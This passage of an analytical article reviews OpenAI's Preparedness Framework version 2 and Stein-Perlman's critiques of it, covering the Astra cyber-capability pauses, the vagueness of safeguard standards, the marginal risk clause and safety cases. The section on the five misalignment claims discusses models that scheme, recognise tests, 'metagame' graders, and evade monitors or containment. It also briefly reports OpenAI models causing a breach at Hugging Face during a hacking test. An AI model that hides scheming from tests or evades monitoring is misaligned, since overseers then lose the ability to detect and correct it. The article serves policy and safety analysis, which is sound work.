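California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher reported no ruling. She noted that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release, and that the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document it relies on under SB 53. That document has no rule linking High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards, so the same accusation would probably be harder to bring again.

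### Critical capabilities and Astra

For Critical capabilities, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, instead of setting a standard for them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before it did. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and thought the cyber threshold sounded "extremely high". OpenAI reached that threshold with Astra in the summer of 2026.

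On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

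OpenAI was also dealing with a security breach that other OpenAI models had caused at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Among the precautions, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

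In the same post, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to "evolve" the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, a stronger word than OpenAI used.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*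 (2026), OpenAI would not give a date for the general release. It released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing down, but it did not halt development. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. Applying the same caution to Critical would have meant stopping all development of Astra on 7 August until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had said only that Critical was possible, and that it paused the work that fell short of its new requirements.

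It is less clear whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard first. Before restarting the large run, it had set new internal requirements and described many of them on 18 August. Under version 2, OpenAI must specify safeguards but need not publish them, so these requirements may satisfy the rule as written. But the August posts list measures for Astra and do not set out a general standard for Critical models. In the 1 September post, four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI said the safeguards must stop malicious users from developing attacks with the model, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

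OpenAI had expected to update the framework before the first Critical model, but the update did not arrive in time. The system card for Astra still used version 2's definition of Critical cyber capability. In it, OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously", which matches how OpenAI read the rule in February. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026.

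## When safeguards count as enough

OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards are good enough, and Stein-Perlman's central complaint was that version 2 doesn't explain what "enough" means. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm associated with misuse". Safeguards against misalignment should "sufficiently minimize the risk associated with a misaligned model" that gets around human control and causes severe harm.

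On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called the requirement to sufficiently minimize the risk "super vague" and wrote that it sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". It restates the goal and would apply equally to a Critical model, so it doesn't specify what a High model needs. He wanted OpenAI to set a level of assurance, meaning how strong the evidence must be before it accepts that its safeguards work. For example, OpenAI could require that expert attackers fail to jailbreak the model within a set number of hours, or that monitors catch 99% of staged attacks.

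In version 2, OpenAI tells staff to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. But it gives no example of a threshold and does not promise to publish the ones it sets. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new version had "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimization means in practice. The appendix on safeguards is longer than anything in the beta, but OpenAI describes it as illustrative and says that many of the techniques need further research.

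### Misuse safeguards

OpenAI lists three claims it could make about each way of misusing a model. "Robustness" means users can't get dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. "Usage Monitoring" means OpenAI catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. "Trust-based Access" means OpenAI gives the model only to people who won't misuse it in this way. As evidence, OpenAI might measure how much effort expert attackers need to break the refusals, how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

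Stein-Perlman thought these were valid approaches and was glad that OpenAI had abandoned the beta's repeat tests of the safeguarded model. He objected to one suggested kind of evidence, the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments, because it can't show much about a sophisticated team that keeps attacking a new model until it succeeds. He wondered whether OpenAI was thinking of harms that become serious only when a hundred teams cause them. A low rate of jailbreaks would not be reassuring for a weapon that one team could use to kill thousands.

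### Five claims about a misaligned model

He was much more worried about the misalignment safeguards, though he credited OpenAI for covering misaligned models inside the company at all. The beta's one sentence on alignment had frustrated him. He thought that a model that never started a Critical-level task without explicit instructions would be nearly enough for safety, but that this was probably hard to achieve and that OpenAI clearly wasn't taking it seriously.

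In version 2, OpenAI lists five claims that it could use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm.

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Possible evidence | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of Autonomous Capability | The model can't carry out tasks by itself | Tests of Long-range Autonomy | Fine, though he might focus on other capabilities |
| Value Alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming | Attempts to provoke bad behaviour; the record of past models | Very concerned |
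| Instruction Alignment | The model follows its instructions, which rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests | Very concerned |
| Reliable and Robust System Oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Staged attacks on the monitors | Could be good, but he expected deep flaws in the assessments |
| System Architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause harm | Attacks on the containment; tests of whether the model can escape from a weaker version of it | Could be good, but he expected deep flaws in the assessments |

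*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety arguments for an AI system usually rely on the claim that the model cannot cause harm, that its developers can stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Value Alignment and Instruction Alignment are arguments that the model is unlikely to try, and OpenAI would support them mainly by watching how models behave.

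Stein-Perlman wrote that this kind of testing "can't really produce strong evidence that models aren't scheming". A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur in testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a million. If OpenAI runs 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that it will see nothing wrong. Over 100 million tasks in ordinary use, the model would do it about 100 times.

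A model that can recognise a test is even harder to deal with, because it could behave well in every test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. OpenAI (2026) now measures a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it. Sometimes the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI can only count the reasoning that a model writes out, so a low count doesn't rule the problem out.

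As OpenAI says in version 2, deception or scheming in a test would be evidence of misalignment, but a test without any deception is much weaker evidence of alignment. The record of past models is even weaker evidence, because a new model may have different goals or be better at hiding them.

Testing the monitors and the containment avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the real model revealing its intentions. OpenAI suggests that testers train a model to be as adversarial as they like, or pretend to be the model themselves, and see whether the monitors catch the hostile behavior. The testers may still be less inventive than the real model, which is one reason to want the details that Stein-Perlman found missing.

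OpenAI is also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such methods could eventually provide evidence that ordinary behavioural tests can't, but version 2 lists them only as possible safeguards.

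### Why one claim may not be enough

OpenAI has to establish only "one or more" of the five claims for each plausible route to severe harm that it knows of. It doesn't say which claims, or how many, a particular model would need. Stein-Perlman worried that a single mistaken assessment could then make the whole plan fail.

Suppose each assessment has a 10% chance of being wrong. If OpenAI relies on one assessment, there is a 10% chance that the safeguards do not work as it believes. If it relies on two independent assessments, and both must be wrong before the model can cause harm, the chance that both are wrong is 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

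This gain shrinks if the two assessments can go wrong for the same reason. Say there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, which would make both assessments wrong. If each assessment still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, the chance that both are wrong is about 5%, not 1%. Value Alignment and Instruction Alignment would probably share such errors. Combining either of them with good containment would help more.

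The number of routes to harm matters too. If there are five routes, each with one independent assessment that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one assessment is wrong is 41%.

Version 2 would allow OpenAI to rely on Value Alignment alone, the claim for which test results are least convincing. OpenAI could reply that "one or more" is a minimum. It says it follows "defense in depth" and may add some of its misuse safeguards to the five claims. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for more evidence.

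### Security controls

The security controls for High models are meant to stop people from stealing the weights. OpenAI lists practices such as layered defences, giving staff only the access they need, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and staged attacks on its own systems. Stein-Perlman thought these were fine directions, but that no one could judge a company's security from principles like these.

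He wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic's policy did. He also wanted stronger principles, such as making it really hard even for staff to download the weights. Ideally, he thought, OpenAI would have a plan for being able to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states and the highest on a scale from the RAND research institute.

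His other main request was for accountability. OpenAI promises regular outside audits of its security and public summaries of the findings, but he thought the public would learn little from these. He preferred transparent external audits, or at least statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. He also asked OpenAI to report security incidents, which it had declined to do in the past. For example, the public learned only later that someone had stolen internal messages in early 2023.

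Stelling and colleagues' results support his complaint about vagueness. They gave OpenAI 10% for explaining what level of security would be sufficient. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got 90% for tying its security measures to capability levels and describing the attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind got 75%, partly for using RAND's levels. OpenAI could therefore have been more specific without inventing a new method. OpenAI did better on outside review of whether safeguards keep working, where its security audits earned it 50%, the highest score.

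### The marginal risk clause

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements because of a competitor. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards may do less to reduce the total risk, because attackers can use the other model. OpenAI says it could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" in that area, subject to four conditions:

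- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must provide evidence of this.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, think the clause points towards such a race. They argue that it makes OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous releases when others make them, and that this supports the case for outside regulation. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticise OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policy then had a comparable clause. They write that such clauses "anchor standards to industry practice rather than absolute risk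 levels".

The worry is reasonable, because if every company may relax its safeguards until they are only slightly better than those of the least careful company, that company strongly influences everyone's standards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits the damage, but safeguards that are better than a reckless competitor's may still be weak. The condition about overall risk should help more, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and several companies could each add a small amount of risk that seemed acceptable on its own.

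Stein-Perlman nevertheless called the new section "good". He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and provide evidence was better than no promise. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. He didn't expect OpenAI to pause on its own if they were, so he preferred that it tell people the truth. He thought the clause slightly reduced its incentive to deceive employees and the public.

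He also thought the dispute was "mostly a red herring". The standards were so vague that OpenAI could presumably always say it met them, and would never have to use the clause.

The framework contains support for his argument that the clause is a red herring which he didn't mention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides in the ordinary way whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step, so it could take a competitor's weak safeguards into account, declare its own sufficient, and make no announcement. This also weakens his defence of the clause, because OpenAI can avoid the public admission that he valued.

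OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits Stein-Perlman's prediction less well. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company argued that it did not owe a misalignment report. It did not claim that its monitoring would have been adequate for one, so it did not treat the standard as something it could always claim to meet. With Astra, it paused some training for two weeks, which he had not expected, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. But OpenAI still decided for itself when those protections were sufficient.

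If OpenAI used the clause as written, it would have to announce that it was doing so. In its 18 August 2026 post on slowing its work, OpenAI described stricter safeguards and did not mention the clause or a competitor's release.

### How others rated the framework

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's version 2 a score of 33%, which is low but the second highest among the twelve frameworks they assessed. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The final column below shows what a company could score by copying the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

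| Area | OpenAI | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 18% | 51% |

Their findings on safeguards agree with Stein-Perlman's main criticism and extend it to the whole industry. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman had also called the other companies' frameworks quite inadequate.

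The two assessments of OpenAI's approach to misalignment can both be right. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 30%, for its measures against losing control of a model, partly because it had written down the five claims. Stein-Perlman thought some of those claims were poor. But Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good it was, and most companies had written very little on the subject.

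Coggins and colleagues sorted the provisions of version 2 by strength, using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. A document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that OpenAI's framework requests some safety measures but demands none, and so guarantees no mitigation. They point to leadership's power to overrule the advisory group and to a line saying that the group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

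The paper is a useful account of who can override whom, but its headline finding is less striking than it sounds. It counts a rule as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and it notes that the framework is materially just a PDF file. By that test, hardly any company policy could demand anything. The paper also faults OpenAI for prioritising only three of 24 categories of AI risk, though some of the others, such as unequal performance across groups, are outside the framework's purpose, and OpenAI deals with many of them elsewhere.

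Coggins and colleagues also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities by dropping that level from the framework. Dropping the level is weak evidence of encouragement, since the beta also allowed those releases. Stein-Perlman's criticism is narrower and harder to answer, because OpenAI could have set a level of assurance without giving up its power to change the policy. The Future of Life Institute's C+ in July 2026 was probably higher than the grade Stein-Perlman or Coggins and colleagues would have given.

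### OpenAI's case for flexibility

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not fixing its standards too firmly. In version 2, OpenAI calls the framework "a living document" and says it will review the framework at least once a year. Tests go out of date, attackers find new methods, and a measure that works for one model may not suit the next. A company that set a numerical target in 2025 might still be working towards it after the main risks had changed.

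In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that this would ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

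That is a good reason to be flexible about methods, but it does not explain why OpenAI can't say how much risk it would accept, or publish its thresholds for a particular model before testing the safeguards. OpenAI was more specific in the monitoring rules it described in August 2026. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can revise these numbers later, and outsiders can ask whether it met them.

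The September guidelines would also make it harder for a team to approve its own work. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must write a dissent report on any holes in the safety case, with a separate estimate of the risk. The team running the training must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious misalignment incident.

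Individual vetoes would be a substantial change from version 2, under which the advisory group can't block anything. The dissent report would also address a weakness in the five claims, because someone would have the job of asking whether the evidence could be misleading. But these rules only cover who examines the evidence and who can stop a run, so the reviewers would still have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally in September and said it was working on a framework to codify them.
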